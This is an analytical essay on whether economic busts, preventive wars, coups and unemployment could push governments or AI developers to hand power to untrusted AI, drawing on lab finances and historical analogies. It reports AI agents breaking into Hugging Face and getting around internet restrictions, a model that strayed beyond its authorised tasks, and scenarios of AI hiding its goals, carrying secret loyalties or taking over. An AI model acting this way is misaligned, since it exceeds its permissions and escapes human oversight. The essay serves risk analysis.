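Prediction market traders put the chance of bankruptcy by 2027 at 9% each for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). As a rough calculation, if the two bankruptcies were independent, the chance of at least one would be 17.2% and the chance of both 0.8%. If one bankruptcy raised the other company's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one would fall to 15.3% and the chance of both would rise to 2.7%.

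With an enlistment rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of the two enlists untrusted AI is about 1.8% in both cases. A bust would raise this figure mainly by making each bankruptcy more likely. If each company's chance of bankruptcy doubled to 18%, the chance of at least one enlistment would be about 3.6%. These market odds are only a rough guide, and a company's leaders may expect ruin well before bankruptcy.

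### The share fall of October and November 2026

Nvidia's share price peaked on 6 October. By 20 November it had fallen 47.5%, while the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares had lost 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Bomey lists several causes, including doubts that AI spending could last, tighter credit and votes to halt the building of data centres. Nvidia also had a leadership crisis, in which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

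Anthropic went public during the sell-off, pricing its shares at $83. Trading began on 19 November. The price reached $115.10 that day, fell to $88.91 by the end of the next day and briefly dropped below $83 the following week. ynet puts the amount raised at about $81 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale, so investors were willing to give one developer more than $100 billion even during the sell-off.

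OpenAI had much more trouble raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but at the end of October it cut its target to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). ynet cites a report that it had raised about $11 billion by early November. By early December it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, given investors more time and postponed its own sale of shares to the first half of 2027.

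Share prices partly recovered after 20 November. On 1 December, Nvidia was about 34% below its peak and Anthropic's shares cost $110.76, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year.

Reports of the same fall can differ widely depending on the dates they use. The Nasdaq lost 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November, but almost 4% in November as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*.

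The recovery was fragile. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December after reports that it would file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that Nvidia then missed the deadline and disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. But in late September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion a year, citing unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's forecast of $35 billion for all of 2026, because a fourth quarter at $70 billion a year would bring in $17.5 billion, half the forecast.

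### Falling prices and unpaid bills

A fall in a company's share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, but doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. The higher cost matters a great deal if the company can't pay its bills from sales, and little otherwise.

Anthropic is fairly well protected from a bust for now. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its ordinary operations brought in more cash than they used. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because its convertible notes rose in value as the company did.

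The danger to Anthropic comes later, when the computing it has ordered arrives. Its five largest deals would then cost an average of about $103 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose to $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Without any revenue, $131 billion would pay for the five deals for about 15 months. Anthropic can probably afford them if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but a few years without growth could ruin it even if its share price held up.

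OpenAI depends more on new money. ynet reports that it will probably burn about $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so the $20 billion it is trying to raise would cover about half of the 2027 shortfall. However, Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* (2026) reports that investors committed $122 billion to it in March. OpenAI also says it has nearly 100 million paying users. The company may have to grow more slowly, but its leaders have little reason yet to expect to lose it.

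CoreWeave came closer to real trouble. It builds data centres with borrowed money and rents out the computing power. In the third quarter it had operating income of $207 million and net interest costs of $846 million. Over nine months it invested $23.6 billion and generated $5.6 billion in cash from operations, so it had to find about $18 billion elsewhere.

By 14 October, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost 11.3% of the debt a year. If a seller of this insurance expects to pay out 60% of the debt after a default, it breaks even at a default rate of about 0.113 ÷ 0.6 = 18.8% a year, which implies a 61% chance of default within five years. The same calculation, using November prices from UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026), gives five-year chances of default of about 22% for the software company Oracle and 11% for Nvidia.

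These figures probably overstate the danger, because sellers also charge for taking on risk. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of bankruptcy by 2029. CoreWeave's shares rose 24.7% in one day in the second week of November (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). That week the company said it would rely more on customers' advance payments and planned to borrow $4 billion at 7% to 7.5%, less than half its bonds' peak yield.

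Advance payments make CoreWeave safer but expose its customers to its failure. If several developers had paid the same cloud company in advance and it went bankrupt, they could all lose their money and their access to computing at once.

### What a desperate developer could do

A developer short of money could bring a product to market sooner by testing it less. Suppose it has cash for six months and a new model that needs four more months of safety tests. If investors want to see three months of sales before they invest, the company runs out of money a month too early. Cutting the tests to two months should close that gap.

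A developer facing ruin could also release a model that it had held back as unsafe. This would bring in revenue immediately, and if the model caused harm, people outside the company would bear much of it.

The last option is for the developer to give its own unproven systems more authority over research, hoping they find a cheaper or better model before the money runs out. This is the clearest case of enlistment. Testing a system less leaves more doubt about what it will do, but doesn't by itself give it new power. Releasing a system gives it access to customers' data and computers, which may count as enlistment, depending on how much customers let it do.

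Some developers plan to give AI more authority over research even if business goes well. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Ruin would probably change how fast a developer hands over authority and how many checks it keeps, so enlistment by a developer would be harder to recognise than a general giving an untrusted AI control of his army.

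Investors can also make it harder for developers to be cautious. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI and chip shares fell worldwide in September after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Chip shares recovered within about a week. A developer with plenty of cash can ignore such a brief fall, but one that has to raise money that week may not be able to.

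Anthropic's founders have some protection from impatient shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while an independent trust elects most of the board. Those votes would also make it hard for worried shareholders to stop the founders from gambling. The trust might stop them, but thezvi doubts that it is much of a safety body and notes that founders and employees together can overrule it.

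### Decisions made while money was plentiful

Developers loosened some safety commitments in 2026 without being close to ruin. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Anthropic made the change because of competition, in a year when it could raise huge sums.

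OpenAI made costly decisions in the other direction. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after another agent got around internet restrictions. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

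These decisions show that rich developers can weaken a promise under competitive pressure and can also give up revenue after a frightening incident. Neither company was ruined, so these decisions are weak evidence about the enlistment rate. OpenAI's pauses also followed embarrassing public failures, when continuing might have hurt the company more than stopping.

OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months. The shelved release may have contributed, but stronger competition from Anthropic could explain this just as well. If OpenAI stays short of money, its next decision about a model it has doubts about will be better evidence of how a developer behaves under financial pressure than anything it did in September.

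### Could a bust make enlistment less likely?

A bust could reduce the danger by cutting computing budgets. Research would be an obvious thing to cut, because customers don't pay for it directly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. With less money for experiments, developers would probably take longer to build systems worth enlisting.

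Less borrowing would slow the whole industry. Bank of America's analysts expect AI-related borrowing to fall from $685 billion in 2027 to $531 billion in 2028, according to UA.News, and a bust could make it fall sooner. Goldman Sachs estimates that bans on new data centres could affect 45% of planned US capacity.

Developers can't easily cancel much of the computing they have ordered. If customers leave, a developer still has to pay for the idle machines, and it could use them for research. Anthropic treats its computing as one pool for customers and research, so it should be able to move capacity between them fairly easily. Weak demand might therefore increase the computing available for research at first. The cuts would come later, when the developer renegotiated its contracts or stopped paying, and even then another company could rent the machines cheaply.

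Existing models would also remain available after a bust. Businesses can already run open models on their own machines, and Pinterest reported cutting the cost of some tasks by more than 92% this way. Tight budgets could slow research into how to check AI systems' goals. The exposure window might then start later but last longer.

Google, Microsoft or Amazon could also buy a failing developer. The new owner would have other income and more to lose from a disaster. It could survive even if the next model failed, so it could take the time to finish the tests. Acquisitions would also leave fewer developers to make a mistake. If each has an independent 1% chance a year of enlisting untrusted AI, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% with five developers and 3.0% with three.

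Creditors could impose similar restraint without a buyer, as they did on the most distressed firms in Aretz and colleagues' hurricane study. But lenders usually watch a borrower's cash and debts, and might not notice if the borrower gave an AI more authority over its research. Some might even welcome the change if it reduced salary costs.

The argument also assumes that the buyer is rich and cautious. If a developer fails in an industry-wide bust, its natural buyers may also be short of money, like the rivals that can't afford the bankrupt airline's aircraft. Goldman Sachs noted that the hyperscalers together spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The winning bid might come from a foreign state or a rival in a hurry. Anthropic's special voting rights might not survive such a sale, since creditors come before shareholders in a bankruptcy.

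The prospect of cautious new owners seems a better reason for optimism than smaller computing budgets. But a developer's leaders make their most desperate decisions before a sale, when they still control the company and hope to keep it.

### Would the damage spread beyond AI?

A bust confined to AI companies would ruin a few developers, while a bust that spread to banks and governments could ruin many other actors in the same year. There is fairly good evidence that the financial system could cope with the milder case. In April 2026, the IMF judged that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". In the autumn, other markets hardly reacted to the fall in AI shares.

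An article on the website Social Europe argues that falling share prices might do limited harm. Shareholders would spend less and specialised funds would suffer, but banks and insurers seem to own few AI shares. The article presents debt as a greater concern, because private credit funds lend heavily to data centres with money from pension funds, insurers and banks, and outsiders don't know exactly who would bear the losses.

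The IMF tested banks against a hypothetical downturn that combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets. Most kept enough capital, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. But banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended the test with weak capital, up from 18% a year earlier.

The Bank of England found in November that Britain's financial system had been resilient, but it also warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of a growing risk that "multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". It was referring to the new links that AI financing creates, indebted governments, and households with less money to spare. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, so a larger fall remained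 possible.

A bust would slow growth and so cut governments' tax revenue. But the Bank of England thinks AI companies' borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, so a bust could also make it cheaper for governments to borrow.

A sharp rise in government bond yields looks more dangerous as a common shock, because it would hurt both governments and AI developers. Governments would pay more to borrow, and Vamvakidis and Wu point out that higher yields could also lower the value of AI assets. An indebted government and an AI developer could then come close to ruin in the same year.

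## Models, labour data and incident reports: AI as a cause of crises

AI could ruin governments by leading to wars, coups or mass unemployment, but the case for this still rests mostly on models and arguments. The measured harm is smaller and falls mainly on young workers in certain jobs and on companies that lose customers to AI.

Crises caused by AI still deserve special attention because they are likely to come when AI is available to enlist. A drought can ruin a government in any year, including years when no AI is worth enlisting. Suppose causes unrelated to AI ruin 20 governments over the next 20 years, and the exposure window covers five of those years. On average, those causes will ruin five governments during the window. If AI ruins another five, all during the window, the total rises by a quarter, but the number of governments ruined while they could enlist an untrusted AI doubles.

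The link between crises caused by AI and the chance to enlist AI is looser in practice. An AI that can replace office clerks may be far too weak to save a government, so job losses could begin years before AI is able to rescue one. The AI that ruins a government may also belong to its enemy, who won't share it.

### Why a declining state might fight now

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked why states fight at all. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there is always some division that would leave both sides better off than fighting. He argued that a state whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep to that division once it is stronger.

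Suppose two states are dividing a territory that yields one unit of value a year. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the war would permanently destroy 10% of the territory's value. Next year, one state's chance of winning will fall to 20%.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 units a year. If it waits, its rival can threaten a war that would give the rival 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units a year. The declining state then has to concede that much, which leaves it with 0.28. The rival could offer it the whole territory for the first year as compensation, but by the fifth year the declining state's total would still be lower than if it had fought.

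A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 either can expect from fighting now. But next year the rising state could demand 0.72, and the *commitment problem* is that nobody could make it keep to the equal split.

If Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of value that war destroys, a patient state prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

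In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is well above 0.1. For a drop from 50% to 20%, the condition holds if the war would destroy less than about 23% of the value.

The condition also implies that a state should not fight a preventive war that would destroy more than half the value, even if it would certainly win today and certainly lose tomorrow. An all-out nuclear war would presumably destroy far more than that, so the model is a better argument for expecting less destructive attacks, such as sabotage, than for expecting a deliberate nuclear war over AI. However, the model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage may only delay the shift in power.

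Powell adds that a government may start a war even when the balance of power between states isn't changing. Suppose the faction in power takes 90% of the state's resources and leaves its domestic rivals 10%. The faction has a 30% chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. With the same 50% chance of victory and 10% destruction, the faction can expect about 0.17 units from an equal split of the territory and 0.37 from war. The state as a whole would get more from peace (0.5 units) than from war (0.45).

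This is close to gambling for resurrection, and it means one crisis caused by AI could lead to another. If job losses made a government unpopular enough, it might have more reason to start a war, even if AI had not affected its army.

### Attacks on AI projects

AI could cause an unusually large and fast shift in power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state kept control of the AI, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, they would also be in danger. The rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project.

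Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of attacks that starts with spying and covert damage to a model's training, then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. A declining state would lose far less by taking the lower steps than by going to war, so it could find them worthwhile even when a war would not be.

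They expect this threat to deter states from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI, and think the stalemate could postpone superintelligence. If so, mutual sabotage might delay the exposure window and make enlistment less likely for some years. But they say such deterrence depends on rational actors who control the AI chips, and even a rational leader is hard to deter if he is already ruined.

Falling behind could also lead an actor directly to enlist untrusted AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit probability of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to lag behind a rival. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that automating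 decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of a launch decision.

A declining state can therefore attack its rival's AI or give more power to its own. These options are partly substitutes, because a state that has set its rival back by three years has less need to trust a system it can't check. A high risk of preventive attack therefore does not necessarily mean a high risk of enlistment, unless the attack starts a longer war that one side begins to lose.

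#### How likely are such attacks?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much less alarmed than Hendrycks and his co-authors. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In that case, the leading state would start the war, and its victim would be more likely to become the ruined actor.

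Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the published version of the study in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). According to Clark, RAND's analysts think the risk depends on how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Clark notes that convincing politicians of AI's importance could therefore make them more willing to attack.

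Many leaders may not expect AI to leave their countries behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect to fall behind has no reason to gamble. It might also be right to stay calm, since Rendall and colleagues report arguments that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and that spying could make any lead short-lived.

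*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a reposted summary of RAND's work, notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't judge. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro gives a reason to worry about the first possibility. He and Alexandre Debs argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments. If rivals could see those investments perfectly, the state would expect an attack and wouldn't invest. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is building.

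AI seems to fit the dangerous case. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often unreliable. Private companies also build much of it for profit. A threat that would deter a defence ministry from starting a weapons programme might not stop dozens of companies from training better models.

Researchers disagree about whether to protect data centres. RAND's analysts suggest dispersing and hardening them so that attacks are harder and achieve less. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify them, because even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. Both may be right. A finished underground data centre discourages attack, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that it could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which would give rivals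 years to strike first.

We can't determine the size of the risk from history. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but such claims are hard to test systematically. As *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, a test has to measure how leaders expected power to shift, and the usual data record only how powerful states were. The theory supports the mechanism well but doesn't provide a reliable number to add to the ruin rate.

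### Coups with fewer accomplices

A coup usually needs many people, and any of them can refuse or warn the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle.

Suppose a plot needs 20 accomplices and each has an independent 5% chance of betraying it. The plot stays secret with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If AI systems replace 17 of the accomplices and never betray the plot, the probability rises to about 86%.

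Forethought's researchers describe three ways AI could help someone stage a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, then have them pass that loyalty on to later systems, including ones that armies buy. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into military robots. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they kept other forces from intervening.

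These scenarios mostly concern AI that is loyal to the plotters. The researchers also consider plotters who unknowingly use an AI only pretending to share their goals. Such a coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The researchers think people are less likely to attempt a coup with an obviously disloyal AI. Untrusted AI falls between these cases, because the plotters know they can't tell whether it is loyal.

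Doubt about an AI's loyalty should deter some plotters, but perhaps fewer than one might expect. Human accomplices can betray a plot independently, whereas copies of one AI model may all stay loyal or all betray it together. A group of copies with a 30% chance of betraying the plot is safer for the plotters than 20 people who each have a 5% chance, because there is a 64% chance that at least one of those people will talk. This comparison leaves out what happens after the coup, when a disloyal AI in charge of the army could remove the plotters as well, while a disloyal officer might demand a ministry.

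A ruler who fears a coup faces a similar choice. If he knows his officers want to remove him, he may prefer an AI whose loyalty nobody has established. He would then be enlisting an untrusted AI to avoid ruin, even if no plotter used AI against him. Forethought's researchers expect political leaders to push for AI that obeys them personally, and a leader who fears a coup has a reason to use it before testing its loyalty.

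AI could also cause coups to cluster. If five armies bought their AI systems from one company, a single hidden loyalty in those systems could threaten five governments at once. Forethought's researchers recommend that a government buy military AI from several suppliers, which would limit the damage within one country. But governments' crises would still be correlated if they all chose the same few suppliers.

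This argument is about future technology and can't yet be compared with real coups. Forethought's researchers say that all three dangers require AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, and that the first two also require governments and armies to rely on it. They cite experiments in which AI systems hid their real goals until they could act on them. These experiments make secret loyalties more believable, but they don't show how often anyone would build them or succeed with a coup.

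### Jobs and public revenue

The effect of AI on employment is easier to measure, and so far it looks much too small to bring down a government. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did not find that AI had displaced workers generally, but it did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Earlier studies also found little general effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of Danish workers with official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours worked. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no clear disruption of the American labour market in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Both studies cover weaker AI systems than those available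 in 2026, so they are poor evidence about future effects.

Total employment can look normal even when there is a large shortfall among young workers. Suppose 8% of all workers are aged 22 to 25, and a fifth of them would normally have one of the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those jobs would then equal 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.3% of total employment. Unemployment would rise by less than that if some of the young people found other work or the employers hired older workers instead.

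Unemployment reached about 26% in Spain and 27% in Greece in 2013, and both countries remained democracies. But in 2011, Spain's governing party had lost an election and Greece's prime minister had resigned. Mass unemployment can therefore ruin a government, in the sense used here, without threatening the political system.

Job losses would also reduce tax revenue. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024. If AI eliminated 5% of the earnings subject to these taxes, the government would lose roughly 4% of its revenue and pay more in unemployment benefits. That would be painful, but much smaller than the shocks that usually cause a default. Higher taxes on the profits of companies that use AI could replace some of the money.

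The danger could be greater in countries that buy AI from abroad. The Philippines earns a lot from call centres and other office work for foreign companies. If those companies replaced these workers with American AI, the Philippines would lose export income and tax revenue, while most of the profits would go to companies it can't easily tax. Several countries with similar industries could plausibly suffer this shock in the same years, but studies of young workers in rich countries can't show how likely that is.

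### Companies that lose customers or suffer attacks

AI has already harmed individual companies. Chegg, an American homework-help company, said in May 2023 that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, and its shares lost nearly half their value in a day. In October 2025 it announced it would cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

A few weeks before its share price collapsed, Chegg announced a study assistant built on GPT-4, a model from the company that made ChatGPT. Chegg used the model in a product and gave it no authority over the business, so this wasn't enlistment. But it shows how a company can come to depend on the technology that is taking its customers. Chegg later sued Google and considered selling itself, which are ordinary responses to a shrinking business.

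One company is weak evidence about how many firms AI competition will ruin, and a count of bankruptcies alone would be unreliable. Managers have an incentive to blame a new technology for older mistakes, and some firms that AI did harm will find a buyer before they fail. A better test would compare failure rates in industries that are more and less exposed to AI, after allowing for debt and falling demand.

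Cyberattacks can ruin a company much faster. KNP, an old British haulage company, collapsed in 2023 within months of hackers locking its data, and about 700 people lost their jobs. The hackers aren't known to have used AI, but AI that makes break-ins cheaper could raise the ruin rate.

Most large companies survive even serious cyberattacks. In 2025, hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, and the company recovered. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that assesses such attacks, estimated that the shutdown affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers or dealers. Smaller suppliers with little cash were in more danger than Jaguar Land Rover itself.

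A single attack can also hit many companies directly. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and many others within hours. Maersk and Merck survived, partly because they could afford to replace thousands of computers. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that did not ruin the company either.

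The spread of AI agents may create more opportunities for shared failures if many companies rely on the same model. A 2026 paper from RAND cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI reported at least moderate use of agents.

Even if AI ruined many companies at once, most would have little power to give an untrusted AI. A failing homework website like Chegg could let it run marketing and accounts. A few ruined electricity companies would matter more than hundreds of such websites, because they could give the AI access to the grid.

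## Historical and military records: do actors copy a rival's risky enlistment?

Actors have copied risky choices even after those choices visibly went wrong. Britain adopted poison gas in 1915 although German gas attacks had failed to take Ypres, and several Mexican powers joined Hernán Cortés after he had lost at least a third of his army. If leaders treated AI the same way, one enlistment could lead to several, even if it helped the first actor little.

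These cases are relevant to the enlistment rate once a first actor has enlisted. They are loose comparisons, because most of the actors weren't ruined and none gave power to a machine.

### Four ways one enlistment could lead to others

A leader may copy an enlistment because it seems to have worked. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a certain AI is good at rescuing governments. A good one would succeed 60% of the time and a bad one 10%, so he expects a 35% chance of success. If he sees it rescue another government, his estimate rises to 53%, and if he sees it fail, his estimate falls to 25%. A visible failure should discourage copying, but a leader who has only a 10% chance of surviving without the AI would still enlist it.

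An actor may also fear what a rival could do with the AI, even before anyone knows how the enlistment turned out. That fear should fade if the rival's attempt fails for good, but not if the rival looks able to fix the problem and try again.

The first enlistment may also break a norm. An official who would once have lost his job for proposing enlistment can now point to a precedent. An ordinary failure wouldn't restore the norm, so others could keep copying, though a horrifying failure might create a stronger norm than the old one.

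Finally, the AI or the company that provides it may offer the same bargain to others. If the first partner collapses, the provider has more reason to seek new partners and offer them better terms. An AI that can run many copies of itself could make these offers all at once. A visible failure would then lead to more offers, even if leaders were less likely to accept each one.

### Poison gas, 1915

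On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of the front. Many defenders panicked, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, had seen the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to exploit it. Allied troops soon had simple masks, and five more gas attacks by 24 May failed to drive them out of the area.

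Britain released gas at Loos on 25 September, the British Army's first use of it, according to the National Army Museum. Fear of the German advantage was one motive. Sir John French, who commanded the British force, wrote that the most effective precaution would be to turn the Germans' own weapon against them. The Allies had denounced the German attack as atrocious, but because Germany had already broken the norm, supporters of retaliation could call it just. The cabinet still needed several meetings to approve using gas.

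British commanders seem to have learned more from their own gas trial than from the German results. After General Douglas Haig watched the successful trial on 22 August, he expected decisive results and argued that the attack should not go ahead without gas.

The air was almost still when the British released gas at Loos. The gas helped some troops advance, but elsewhere it hung around the British trenches, and cylinders leaked. In three days it caused 2,639 casualties and seven deaths among the British, and the offensive didn't break through.

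Britain kept using gas. Engineers replaced the faulty connections, and British troops went on to carry out 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks. The head of the British gas troops attributed the trouble at Loos to difficult conditions and improvisation. A ruined leader could likewise explain away another government's disaster with AI by deciding that the government had used the AI badly.

Britain might have adopted poison gas even if Germany had not used it first, because both sides faced the same deadlock in the trenches. France and Germany had already tried irritant gases before Ypres. The apparent copying may therefore be partly a shared response to the same problem, as with many clusters of coups.

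How quickly countries copied a rival's gas weapons depended heavily on their industry. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, but France had no mustard-gas shells of its own until March 1918, and Britain had none until that September. Russia needed more than a year to respond to German gas with its own, and all the casualties in its second gas attack were Russian. An actor could copy a rival's enlistment of an AI much faster, because it might only need access to an AI that already exists.

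The norm against gas partly recovered. In the Second World War, the main enemies in Europe stockpiled gas but didn't use it against each other, probably in part because they feared retaliation. Japan did use it in China, which had little ability to retaliate with gas. Fear of a rival can therefore prevent copying as well as cause it, though this fear is less likely to deter a ruined leader.

### The alliances with Cortés

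In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) gives a longer version of Shulman's comparison between a state that accepts an AI's help and the local powers that joined Cortés. He argues that a small force with only moderately better technology and diplomacy can conquer a large region if it can ally with some of the locals against others. In his AI scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

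Cortés landed with about 500 men in 1519, when the Mexica of Tenochtitlan led the Triple Alliance, often called the Aztec Empire. According to the historian interviewed in El País' *Isabel Bueno*, the ruler of Cempoala proposed an alliance to Cortés. Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica, fought the Spaniards before joining them. Chalco joined after the Spaniards carried out a massacre at Cholula. Ariza Calderón (2019) notes in *Nuevos aliados de los expedicionarios* that some authors think local people had concluded that joining the Spaniards was safer than fighting them.

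The Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan around 30 June 1520. According to Pastrana Flores's *Las fuerzas del Excan tlahtoloyan y la alianza hispano-tlaxcalteca* (2020), between a third and half of his army died, including many of his local allies, and he lost all his artillery. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, so everyone there must have known about the defeat.

One faction in Tlaxcala wanted to kill the Spaniards and make peace with the Mexica. Noticonquista (2020), a history website of Mexico's national university, says that a lord who favoured the alliance with the Spaniards called the faction's leader a coward and a traitor and pushed him down some steps. Tlaxcala then sent the Mexica envoys away.

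Historians give different reasons for this decision. Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, emphasises loyalty to a pact, but adds that Tlaxcala had no guarantee the Mexica would keep the peace they offered. Navarrete (2021), in *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores*, emphasises self-interest, because Tlaxcala's rulers demanded better terms from Cortés before they fed his men. That fits the fourth mechanism, since Cortés, the provider, had been weakened by failure and had to offer more.

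Other powers joined Cortés after his defeat. In October 1520, a ruler in the Mixtec region agreed with Cortés and the Tlaxcalans to conquer his own neighbours in the name of the king of Spain. Navarrete writes that he did so without any Spaniards. By December, part of the ruling family of Tetzcoco, a founding member of the Triple Alliance, had changed sides. The editorial commentary in *The Native Conquistador* (2015), a translation of Alva Ixtlilxochitl's seventeenth-century history, describes such allies as crucial to the victory. In 1521, Chalco renewed its alliance and promised carpenters for Cortés's boats, according to Noticonquista (2021).

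Several lakeside towns did not join Cortés until the final siege. In a letter reproduced as *Cortes Gains More Indian Allies*, he claimed that they had seen him win every day and were suffering raids by his allies. If he was right, they joined both because they had learned from his victories and because they feared his allies, though he was writing to impress the king.

Tlaxcala's decision is the best test of how actors respond to failure, because later partners had also seen Cortés and the Tlaxcalans win a campaign around Tepeaca and may have been copying a success. Smallpox also makes the later partners' decisions harder to interpret. It killed the new Mexica ruler, Cuitláhuac, after about 80 days in power, while he was offering tribute exemptions to keep his allies and seeking new ones. Several powers may have joined Cortés because the epidemic had weakened the Mexica, whether or not others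 had joined first.

Navarrete describes rulers who wanted to recover lost positions, win dynastic disputes or escape Mexica domination. Their choices show that actors will use a dangerous outsider for local aims. But most of these powers weren't ruined, so the cases don't show how often a ruined actor would do the same.

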